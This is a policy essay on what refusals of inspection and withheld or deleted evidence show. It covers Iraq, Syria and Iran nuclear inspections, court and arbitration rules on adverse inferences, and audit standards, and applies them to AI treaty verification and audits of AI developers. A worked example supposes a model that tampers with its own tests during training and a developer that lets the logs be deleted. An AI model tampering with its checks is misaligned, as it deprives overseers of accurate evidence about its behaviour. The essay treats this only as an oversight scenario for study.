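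In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Under paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, and any failure to "cooperate fully" in carrying out the resolution, would be a further material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to defeat the purpose of Iraq's obligations. Governments later disagreed about whether either was enough alone, and about who could decide the consequences. But the rule did not require anyone to find a weapon, so Iraq could be in material breach without having any stockpiles, and this is roughly what happened.

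Inspectors returned that month, with Blix now leading the teams that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In February 2003 he told the Security Council that Iraq had almost always given access promptly but had not accounted for its old weapons, including about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, though he did not rule it out. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had told the Council nine days earlier that "the facts and Iraq's behavior" showed that Iraq was concealing efforts to produce more weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

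The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. It found a small number of old chemical munitions, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended. It attributed his ambiguity about the weapons mainly to his fear of Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s. He wanted the UN to believe he had no such weapons, so that it would lift sanctions, but wanted Iran to think he might. Some of his generals were surprised to learn, shortly before the invasion, that there were none.

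Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi records, doubts that the ambiguity was a deliberate bluff. She argues that Iraq had lied for so long that its leaders feared further admissions would bring more punishment, and that they struggled to make their own officials cooperate. The economists' argument that silence reveals the worst fails under either explanation. If the survey group is right, Iraq would have lost some of its protection against Iran by proving its innocence, while Braut-Hegghammer's explanation implies that it could hardly have given a convincing account even when it wanted to.

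An AI developer could get into the same position by secretly deleting a model it was never allowed to train. An auditor who found traces of the model would ask where it had gone, and the developer could not show that it hadn't kept a copy.

### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the rubble and put up a new building there. In 2008 the American government said the destroyed building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. The IAEA asked to visit, and Syria let inspectors in once, that June. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria said the site had held a non-nuclear military building and the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. It then refused further visits to Dair Alzour and kept inspectors out of three other sites that might have been connected with it.

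In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. This was a substantive violation, whereas the finding against North Korea in 1993 had concerned access. The Board could go further without inferring the reactor from the refusal, because the agency had pictures of the building, information about Syria's purchases and the uranium particles from its one visit.

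Later evidence has supported the Board. In 2024 inspectors were finally able to take samples at the three other sites, and in September 2025 the IAEA reported finding many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's said it had no information to explain the particles and agreed to let inspectors return. The particles don't show exactly what happened at that site, but they make it much harder to believe that Syria was only protecting unrelated military secrets.

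### Iran

Iran's case is still open. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for safety reasons, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of a later IAEA report on an Iranian news site. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, and Iran then kept the inspectors from returning.

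An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections could restart, but Iran declared it over in November. In February 2026 satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrances to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked for access to check the material. Iran refused on the grounds that the site had been illegally attacked. At the end of the month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

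In another resolution in June 2026, the Board deeply regretted that Iran had still not provided information and access, and stated that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion (IAEA, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to this resolution and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access. But the Board was recalling its finding of June 2025, which came before the bombing and concerned undeclared material. This misdating could lead a reader to think that Iran's non-compliance consists only of keeping inspectors away from bombed buildings.

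On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia, which can each veto Council action, voted against, so the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act. In November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". It couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but inspectors had never seen, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

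Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged facilities "materially impossible". This could justify keeping inspectors out of a collapsed tunnel, but not withholding a written report on what was in it. Iran's fear of more attacks better explains why it withheld the report, which would reveal to its enemies where the uranium is. Military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, so Iran might hide its stockpile even if it had diverted nothing. Its president has also said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, so it may be withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations.

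These motives make the refusal weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime, but it still counts as evidence because Iran has also declined to take smaller steps. The IAEA says it is ready to consider Iran's safety and security concerns, and has suggested a gradual return. Iran let inspectors into its nuclear power station at Bushehr in September and October 2026 but gave them no access to the other facilities they asked to see. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still near Isfahan. If inspectors eventually find all of it there, the refusal will not have hidden any diversion, but Iran will still have broken its duty to give access.

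### What the cases support

When observers judged a refusal correctly, they usually had good evidence apart from the refusal itself:

| Refusal or obstruction | Main evidence apart from the refusal | What observers suspected | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Photographs of the departing trucks | A secret nuclear programme | Iraq admitted to one |
| North Korea, 1993 | Samples that didn't match the declaration; satellite pictures | Hidden plutonium | Inspectors never established how much, if any |
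| Iraq, 1998 to 2003 | Gaps in the records of old weapons; intelligence that proved wrong | Hidden stockpiles | There were none |
| Syria, 2008 to 2011 | Pictures of the building; uranium particles | An undeclared reactor and related sites | More uranium particles, at one related site |
| Iran, since 2025 | Traffic at the tunnels; earlier undeclared material | Possible diversion | Not yet known |

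Powell mistakenly treated Iraq's evasiveness as a sign that it still had weapons. Observers can also wrongly conclude that a country is hiding nothing, particularly when it grants partial access. The two officials who visited the North Korean building in 1992 saw nothing nuclear, and without the satellite pictures they might have crossed it off their list, as they did with another site they visited that month.

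These cases can't show how often a refusal hides a violation. They are few, and they became famous because the stakes were high and the inspectors were already suspicious. Blix told the Security Council that inconsistencies like North Korea's were not unusual at first, and that inspectors normally cleared them up by looking more closely. Carlson likewise mentions less serious cases of undeclared material that the agency's staff settled without involving the Board. These lesser-known cases probably include countries that briefly refused something and turned out to be innocent.

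The Board's choices also affect which cases become known. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material or activities, but the Board did not find either in non-compliance. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, asked why the Board had not reported them to the Security Council. Carlson counts six countries that the Board had found in non-compliance by 2022. Two of them, Romania and Libya, came to its attention mainly because their governments revealed what had happened. A list of such findings therefore leaves out some violations and includes others that involved no refusal.

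### Inspections under an AI agreement

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers how inspectors might enforce international limits on the size of AI training runs and data centres. At a data centre, they would check the chips' serial numbers against a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, calculate the site's total computing power and look for tampering. At a developer's offices, they would review code and training transcripts, check that the company had run its safety tests properly and interview staff. They could visit regularly, stay permanently or make short-notice challenge inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

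Wasil and colleagues point out that all these inspections need the suspected country's permission. They suggest combining inspections with methods that don't need it, including satellite images, whistleblowers, customs and financial records, and estimates of a site's electricity use.

Inspectors can estimate what a closed data centre is capable of from the electricity it draws. Suppose a country refuses to open a site that draws 100 megawatts, and that each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The site could run about 71,000 chips and complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. If the agreement prohibited such runs, the refusal would leave serious doubt about whether the country had complied. A site that drew only one megawatt would need 11 years, or more than two years with chips five times as efficient,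 so inspectors could tolerate a refusal there more easily.

The estimate can't show whether the larger site is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A country can also disguise its electricity use, for example by putting a data centre inside a power station. But, as with North Korea's plutonium, the large training run that produces a model is much harder to hide than the finished model, which fits on a few disks.

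Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a more complete system. It would check that a country's declared use of AI chips was what the country claimed, and that the country had no undeclared use. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features built into the chips, which could keep records of what the chips do;
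- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If a country refused to let inspectors interview an engineer, monitoring devices between the chips might still reveal an undeclared training run. The refusal would then matter less, because the inspectors could answer their question another way. If the devices showed only declared work, the inspectors might not need the interview.

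A government could refuse several of the layers at once, even though they work largely independently, as Baker and colleagues say. To hide a training run, it could deny interviews, disconnect the sensors and withhold the chips' records. That would leave only intelligence and any employee brave enough to talk. The technical layers also need much more research before they would be hard to evade, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. An early agreement might therefore offer few other ways to check on a country that refuses an inspection. Negotiators could reduce this problem by having the sensors installed before any dispute and requiring continuous readings. To stop the readings, a country would then have to disconnect sensors that were already working, which would be hard to explain as caution about a new request.

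The literature is less settled on what inspectors should conclude from a refusal. Wasil and colleagues leave the response to violations for future work. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that an agreement could either presume that non-cooperation indicates a substantive violation, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a procedural violation.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than the footnote suggests. Paragraph 19 lets the Board report a country without deciding whether it diverted anything, as the Board did with North Korea. An AI agreement that copied paragraph 19 would let its governing body declare that it was "not able to verify" that a country had stayed within the limit on training runs. Under the footnote's stronger rule, the body would have to treat the country as having exceeded the limit. After Iraq, negotiators have good reason to prefer the weaker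 version, at least where a mistaken finding might lead to war.

### When the developer refuses and the state does not

Many leading AI developers are private companies, so a company might lock out inspectors whom its government had agreed to admit. Under the general international law of state responsibility, a government is not normally responsible for what a private company does. It is responsible if the company acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government adopts the company's conduct as its own.

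A government can also break its promise without giving any such instructions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on all nuclear material used for peaceful purposes within a country's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whoever owns it. If an AI agreement contained a similar promise about data centres, the government would have to make private owners comply. The United States has prepared for companies that refuse chemical inspections. American law prohibits the refusal, and officials can seek a warrant to enter.

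Suppose an AI treaty gives each country five days to admit inspectors after a request. A developer turns them away on the first day, the government gets a warrant, and the inspectors enter on the fourth. The developer has obstructed the inspection, but the government has kept its promise. If the government instead does nothing and the five days run out, it has breached its duty to provide access, even if it never spoke to the developer. It usually can't excuse the breach by saying its courts refused the warrant, because a country may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

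A developer's refusal is evidence mainly about the developer, which may be hiding a training run from its own government as well as from inspectors. If the government could easily have forced the developer to let inspectors in but chose not to, that is some evidence that the government knows what they would find. The evidence is much weaker if the government never passed a law that would let it force access.

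Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer based in one country rents a data centre in another. The host government can let inspectors into the building and show them the chips, but it may have no power over the staff abroad who control the logs. The developer's home government may be able to order those staff to produce the logs but have no authority to open the building. If only the host has signed the agreement, it can admit the inspectors on time and they may still be unable to verify what the chips were doing.

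## When courts and regulators infer the worst from withheld evidence

Inspectors who can't find out what the chips were doing can report that, but a court has to decide who wins. If one side withholds the decisive document and the judge ignores the gap, that side will often benefit, because the other side usually has to prove its case. Courts therefore sometimes draw an adverse inference, meaning they conclude that the withheld evidence would have counted against the party that withheld it.

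The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The party controls the evidence.
2. It had a duty to produce it.
3. It was able to produce it.
4. It has no good excuse for failing to.
5. The evidence bears on the fact in dispute.

If all five premises are true, the court may conclude that the evidence would probably have hurt the party. Each premise rules out an innocent explanation for withholding the evidence, so few parties with nothing to hide would refuse to produce it. This is why a refusal raises the probability that the evidence is damaging.

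Even if a court infers that withheld evidence is unfavourable, it needs a further step to infer the disputed fact. An unfavourable March log, for example, might only show that staff read a few alerts late.

### What control proves

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain reported 44 deaths and took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between countries. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court found that Britain had not proved who laid the mines. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions, but the Court required more certainty for such a grave charge.

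Britain also argued that, whoever laid the mines, Albania must have known about them. The Court held that a country's control over its waters neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But that control keeps the victim away from direct evidence, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

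Plenty of circumstantial evidence led the Court to conclude that Albania had known about the minelaying. Albania watched the channel so closely that it had fired towards British cruisers in May. After the explosions it protested about Britain's minesweeping but never about the minefield, and it held no inquiry, although Greece set one up immediately. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, at times only about 500 metres from the shore. They also sent a blacked-out ship past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers heard its engine from 1,800 metres away and saw the ship from 570 metres.

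A developer has similar control over its data centre. If it withholds the records of a training run, an investigator can fairly rely more than usual on electricity bills, staff rotas and what the managers did next. The developer's control does not by itself prove that its managers knew what happened in every run.

The same judgment dealt with an open refusal, from which the Court inferred nothing. Albania claimed that the British ships had orders to spy on its coastal defences. A destroyer's commander had described those defences in a report that referred to a set of naval orders, so the Court asked Britain for the orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The Court decided that it could not draw a conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events suggested. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the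 normal position, and had not fired even after hitting the mines.

The Court had good evidence of what the ships did, so it needed the orders less. It was still rather generous to Britain, since the orders would have been the best evidence of what the crews were told to look for.

### Duty, ability and excuse

In international arbitration, companies take a dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court. These tribunals usually can't force anyone to hand over a document, so they rely heavily on adverse inferences. Many follow the International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020).

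Under these rules, one party requests a document, the other may object, and the tribunal decides if they can't agree. The tribunal may draw an adverse inference only if a party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce a document that the tribunal ordered or that the party did not object to in time. A party that objects on time is therefore safe from the inference until the tribunal rules. This refines the earlier distinction between a reasoned objection and a refusal.

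The permitted objections cover most of the innocent reasons for withholding evidence. They include legal privilege, unreasonable burden, government secrecy, and commercial or technical confidentiality, though the tribunal must find claims of secrecy or confidentiality compelling. A party may also object that a document, such as a log, was lost or destroyed, but it must show that this is reasonably likely.

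As with managed access, confidentiality is a weaker excuse for withholding a document once the tribunal offers a way to protect it. The tribunal can arrange for the parties to keep the document confidential or, in exceptional cases, appoint an independent expert to read it and report only on whether the objection to disclosing it is sound.

The document must also be relevant to the case and material to its outcome. If a customer claims that a developer's model leaked its data, the tribunal has no reason to infer anything from the developer's refusal to disclose its engineers' pay. Even when every condition is met, the tribunal "may" draw the inference under the rules, so it can find the other evidence more convincing.

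### When the evidence no longer exists

Destroyed evidence needs its own rule because the party can no longer produce it. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic information. EDRM's *Rule 37* gives the version in force since December 2015, with the drafting committee's explanation.

The judge first asks whether the party was in a lawsuit or could expect one, and so should have kept the information, and whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. The judge then asks whether anyone can restore the information or find it elsewhere. If so, the inquiry ends. If not, and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm. For example, the judge might let both sides tell the jury about the loss so that the jury can weigh it with the other evidence.

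A judge may use the strongest measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. These measures are presuming that the information was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, and ending the case in the other side's favour. The committee advised judges not to use them, even after finding intent, if the lost information was relatively unimportant.

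According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, several federal appeals courts before 2015 had accepted negligence as enough for an adverse inference, at least in some circumstances. The committee rejected this because negligence "does not logically support that inference". A careless company loses both favorable and unfavorable records, so the loss does not show which kind they were. A court that presumes they were unfavorable could harm a company whose lost records would have helped it.

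This is mostly right, although an accidental loss could be weak evidence of a violation when the dispute is about carelessness. The rule also means that someone who destroys a log and leaves no sign of the motive may escape the inference, and the other side must then do without the log.

By contrast, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about American companies, may presume that lost information was unfavourable if the party acted recklessly, even without intent, according to *Chapter V · Depositions And Discovery*. That would cover a developer that knew its system was about to erase important logs and didn't care enough to stop it.

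Rule 37(e) applies only to lost information. If a party still has the information and disobeys an order to produce it, another part of Rule 37 lets the judge treat the other side's version of the facts as established for that lawsuit. Such a ruling is partly a punishment, so it is poor evidence of what the withheld documents contain.

### Filling the gap in anti-dumping cases

A company is dumping if it sells goods abroad at an unfairly low price, typically below what it charges at home. The US Department of Commerce investigates such sales and calculates a dumping margin, roughly the gap between the two prices, which determines the extra duty on the goods. The department needs the foreign company's sales records to do this but cannot subpoena them, as *Striking a Balance* (2018) explains. The threat of an adverse inference gives the company a reason to cooperate.

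Under the US statute in govinfo's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, the Commerce Department may fill a gap in its evidence with whatever other facts it has, whether the company withheld the information, missed the deadline, seriously impeded the investigation, or supplied figures that nobody could verify. But it may choose facts that are bad for the company only if the company failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability".

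Suppose Commerce has two figures for an exporter's margin: 8% from its last review of the exporter, and 40% from the American competitors who asked for the investigation. If the exporter lost its sales records in a flood and supplied everything it could reconstruct, Commerce should use whichever figure the evidence supports better. If the exporter ignored the questionnaire, Commerce may choose 40%, but it must first check the competitors' figure against independent sources as far as practicable.

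Without this threat, an exporter with a true margin of 25% would be better off staying silent and accepting 8%. According to an official explanation of the law published by the U.S. Court of International Trade, Commerce can't prove that it chose the best substitute, because that would require comparing the substitute with the missing information.

Congress expanded the adverse rule in 2015. Commerce may now apply the highest of the available margins to an uncooperative company, based on its evaluation of what happened. It does not have to estimate what the margin would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that the figure reflects commercial reality. This gives companies more reason to cooperate, but it makes the margin less informative about their actual prices. A margin of 40% does not necessarily mean that the exporter was selling at 40% too little.

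An AI regulator could adopt only the first half of this method. If a developer withheld its training logs, the regulator would first check the cloud provider's bills, the monitoring contractor's counts and earlier audits. These might settle the question before the regulator had to decide what the refusal meant.

### The EU's presumption of a defect

European consumers can use a similar rule against software makers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products without proof that the manufacturer was at fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product. Artificial intelligence was one reason for the revision, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022), which covers the original proposal.

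Suppose an AI health app tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and she is hospitalized. She sues the developer but has no access to its safety tests. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as screenshots and medical records, the court must require the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider trade secrets and other legitimate interests. It can order everyone to keep secrets confidential and have the developer present the evidence in a form that an outsider can understand.

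If the developer still fails to disclose the evidence, the directive requires the court to presume that the app was defective, whereas the arbitration rules and Rule 37(e) leave the inference to the decision-maker's discretion. The court does not have to find that the developer meant to hide anything, so the presumption is easier to trigger than the strongest measures under Rule 37(e).

The developer may rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the app gave the correct dose in every version it released and that the screenshots were fake. The user must still prove that she suffered harm and link it to the defect, although another presumption in the directive helps her establish that link when the harm is typical of the defect.

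A developer that discloses everything may also face a presumption of a defect. If the technology is so complex that the user still has excessive difficulty proving her case, and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. But she has to show more to get this presumption than she would if the developer had withheld evidence.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. It may be unclear which directive covers a model released in November 2026 and substantially retrained in January 2027. The new directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

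Only an injured person, or someone acting for one, can use the presumption, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. An auditor who doesn't receive the dosage tests can't rely on the directive to call the app defective. A presumed defect in one user's case also doesn't establish that the developer broke its duties under the AI Act, a separate question with a different burden of proof.

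### The right to stay silent

The argument for an adverse inference assumes a duty to answer, which someone with a right to silence does not have. How far this right extends depends on who is silent and in what kind of case.

In Griffin v. California (1965), a man on trial for murder did not testify, and the prosecutor told the jury that the defendant must know how the victim died. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that neither the prosecutor nor the judge may invite a jury to treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt, because doing so would penalise the defendant for using a constitutional right.

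The Court was less protective in Baxter v. Palmigiano (1976). Prison officials had accused an inmate of inciting a disturbance, and told him he could stay silent at his disciplinary hearing but that they would hold his silence against him. The Court allowed this. It observed that the Constitution also permits adverse inferences in civil cases when people refuse to testify in response to evidence against them. But the officials could not have punished the inmate for his silence alone; they needed other evidence, much as the judges in the Corfu Channel case did.

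In the United States, companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so a developer can't use it to withhold its logs. An engineer who deleted the logs can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate him. His silence is weaker evidence against his employer than against him, because he may be protecting only himself.

European law gives companies some protection. Orkem v Commission (1989) arose when the European Commission, investigating a suspected cartel of plastics makers, ordered the French company Orkem to answer a list of questions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could make the company supply facts and documents, even if these helped to prove the case against it, but not give answers that amounted to admitting a violation the Commission had to prove. The Court upheld questions about who had attended the producers' meetings but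 struck down some that would have made Orkem confess to fixing prices.

If the courts apply the same principle to the AI Act, the Commission could demand a developer's alert log and ask who was on duty in March, but it could not make the developer answer "Why did you fail to manage this risk?" A developer that declined to answer that question would not have committed an access breach, and nobody should infer anything from its silence.

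The right to be heard is another limit. EU institutions must hear a company before taking a measure against it. In anti-dumping cases, the US Department of Commerce normally has to tell a company what is wrong with its response and, where practicable, let the company correct or explain it. The warning protects companies that misunderstood the request. It also makes continued silence more telling, because a company that received a clear second request can no longer claim it was confused.

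### An example with deleted training logs

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to halt any training run in which the model tampers with its own tests, and to restart the run only if a senior manager approves. A run ends on 31 March. Its logs would show whether the model tampered and whether anyone halted the run. The developer automatically deletes such logs after 60 days, so the logs from this run will be gone on 30 May.

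In one version of the story, the auditor gives notice of the audit on 10 July. In the other, the auditor gives notice on 20 May and tells the developer to keep all its training logs, but the logs disappear on 30 May anyway.

| Premise | Notice on 10 July | Notice on 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer had the only copy | The developer had the only copy |
| Duty | None, unless another rule required it to keep the logs | It had to keep the logs, if the auditor had a right to them |
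| Ability | It had nothing left to produce | It had ten days to switch off the deletion |
| No good excuse | Routine deletion is a good excuse | Depends on why nobody switched it off |
| Relevance | The logs would have shown whether anyone halted the run | The logs would have shown whether anyone halted the run |

If the notice came in July, the argument fails. *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))*, which covers an earlier version of the American rule, explains that this kind of deletion is part of ordinary computer use and often has nothing to do with any dispute. The auditor can't verify that the developer kept its promise, but the missing logs are not evidence that the developer broke it. This would change if the developer had an earlier reason to expect a lawsuit. If the model had caused a public accident in April and the victims had threatened to sue, a federal court could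 find that the developer should have stopped the deletion then, even though no auditor had contacted it yet.

If the developer received notice in May, the reason for the deletion is crucial. The storage team may have been told to keep everything but missed one server, the notice may have sat unread in a manager's inbox, or the manager may have read it and told the team to let the deletion run. Only the manager's instruction shows the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its strongest measures. Leaving the notice unread is negligence, but missing one server may not be, because the rule requires reasonable steps rather than perfect ones.

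Even the manager's instruction might not be enough in an American court. The committee behind Rule 37(e) warned that a duty to keep records for another purpose isn't necessarily a duty to keep them for litigation, so the judge would have to ask whether the developer could have expected litigation. The same deletion could therefore be a clear access breach under the audit law but fall outside Rule 37(e) in a later case about harm from the model.

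The auditor or judge should look for a substitute for the withheld evidence before inferring anything from its absence. If the cloud provider's records show that the chips worked without a break throughout the run, nobody halted it, although the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model gave the developer reason to. If the chips stood idle for nine hours on 12 March, that is some evidence that the developer kept its promise.

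If the manager deliberately let the logs disappear to keep them from the auditor, and no other evidence can replace them, a court or regulator with the power to do so could infer that the logs were unfavourable. The most natural inference would be that the model tampered with its tests and nobody halted the run. It would go too far to infer that the model is dangerous now, or that the developer broke the same promise in other runs.

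### Courts and private auditors

Before drawing an adverse inference, a judge can order the party to produce the evidence, rule on its objections and hear its explanation. The party can usually appeal, and the inference normally applies only to the case at hand. Regulators such as Commerce are subject to some of the same safeguards. A statute limits what they may infer, and companies can challenge their decisions in court.

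A private auditor often has none of this. It may have to interpret its own right of access, and so judge a dispute to which it is a party. It can't make the storage team testify about the manager's instruction. Its report may reach customers, investors and regulators, who could act on it before the developer has a chance to answer. Unlike a judge, the auditor doesn't have to decide for either side and can leave the question open, so it has less need for a rule about what to infer from missing evidence.

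The auditor can still use the same reasoning in its own work. If logs disappear ten days after a notice, it should search harder for copies, interview more people and trust the developer's other assurances less. It can also establish the premises separately, since it can usually find out who held the logs, when the notice arrived and when the logs were deleted, and it may obtain the manager's message. It has much less support for stating as a finding that the developer failed to halt the run. Anyone who wants AI auditors to draw adverse inferences themselves would need to give the developer a chance to respond first and someone independent to appeal to.

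A reasonable objection to this caution is that auditors in Illinois are more likely to be too lenient than too harsh, because the developer chooses and pays them, and a ban on inferences gives a timid auditor another reason to say nothing. But an auditor can be blunt without drawing an adverse inference. It can report that a manager let the system delete the logs ten days after being told to keep them, and that it therefore could not verify the promise to halt the run.

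International arbitration already separates the job of recording a refusal from the job of deciding what it implies. Under the International Bar Association's rules, a tribunal can appoint an expert who may ask the parties for documents, samples, or access to their systems and sites. If a party fails to comply with a proper request, the expert must record the failure and describe how it affected the answer to the tribunal's question. The parties can then examine what the expert examined and respond to the report. After hearing them, the tribunal decides whether to infer anything from the refusal.

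## How an auditor should record and report a refusal

Financial auditors have detailed rules on what to report when a company withholds evidence. In many countries they follow an international standard, *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*. For companies listed in the United States, they follow *AS 3105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that spent more than a decade trying to inspect audit firms in China. In both standards, a scope limitation means that the auditor couldn't get evidence they needed.

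### When a company limits a financial audit

Suppose a retailer won't let its auditor watch the annual stock count. If this is likely to affect the auditor's opinion on the accounts, ISA 705 requires the auditor to:

1. ask the managers to lift the limit;
2. tell the board if they refuse, unless everyone on the board is also a manager;
3. look for another way to get the evidence;
4. if there is none, qualify the opinion, withdraw from the audit or give no opinion.

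The board can overrule its managers but may not know what they have refused. If the board supports the refusal, the company can't later blame it on one difficult manager.

For the third step, the auditor might count the stock a month later and work backwards using the delivery and sales records. If this provides enough evidence, ISA 705 does not treat the missed count as a scope limitation. The PCAOB's *AI 23* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") treats a count that the auditor missed because of timing the same way.

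If no other evidence will do, the auditor has to judge how much of the accounts the problem could affect. ISA 705 sets out the choices in a table much like this one:

| What the auditor knows | The problem is limited to part of the accounts | The problem affects the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| There is a serious error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| There is too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

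In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for the part in question. In an adverse opinion, it concludes that the accounts are wrong. In a disclaimer, it gives no opinion.

An AI auditor could make the same choice. If a developer withholds the alert log for March but the logs for the other eleven months show that staff reviewed alerts on time, the auditor could report that they did so, except possibly in March. If the developer withholds every log and there is no other evidence, the auditor should give no opinion on whether staff review alerts. If the developer provides all the logs and they show that staff ignored alerts throughout the year, the auditor should report that the developer broke its promise.

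Under ISA 705, an auditor can give an adverse opinion only after "having obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence", so it can't give one as a harsher disclaimer just because the company was uncooperative. Under AS 3105, an auditor who believes that the accounts are seriously wrong must say so, and can't disclaim an opinion to avoid an argument.

The standards differ on when to withdraw. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, ISA 705 requires the auditor to withdraw where possible, and to disclaim an opinion only if it can't. Under AS 3105, an auditor ordinarily disclaims an opinion when the client has significantly limited the audit. The AS 3105 approach suits AI audits better, because an auditor who quietly withdraws leaves the public with no report and the developer free to hire someone else.

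### How a limit raises the risk of fraud

Under ISA 705, the auditor chooses the same opinion whether a fire destroyed the stock records or the managers withheld them, because the same evidence is missing. But limits that managers impose may also affect "the auditor's assessment of fraud risks". A retailer that won't allow a stock count might be hiding empty shelves. The auditor should be less willing to take the managers' word about other things, but it doesn't report that the shelves are empty.

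The effect can be fairly small. Suppose the refusal of the March log raises the probability that staff neglected alerts in other months too from 10% to 15%, where neglect means never opening one alert in 20. The auditor wants to bring this probability down to 1% by checking a random sample of alerts from those months. Before the refusal, it would have needed a sample of 47, all of them opened. Now it needs 56. (If it can, the auditor should draw the sample from the monitoring contractor's copy, in case the developer has removed any alerts.)

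### Do the standards support adverse inferences?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private audits for the leading AI developers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the paper recommends that auditors "make adverse inferences consistent with established practice in other assurance systems", citing ISA 705 and AS 3105 as examples.

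Neither standard supports drawing an adverse inference in the legal sense. Under both, the auditor should qualify or withhold its opinion. ISA 705's sentence about fraud risks comes closest, but it affects how the auditor carries out the rest of the audit, not what the auditor concludes about the missing evidence.

Brundage and colleagues may have meant only that a refusal should prevent a clean report, which the standards do support. They also want a fair way to arbitrate disputes between auditors and developers, one of the safeguards that courts have and private auditors usually lack. But an auditor who took the recommendation literally could report that the developer ignored its alerts in March, and cite in support a standard that forbids adverse opinions without enough evidence. According to a note on the first page, most of the paper's 48 authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

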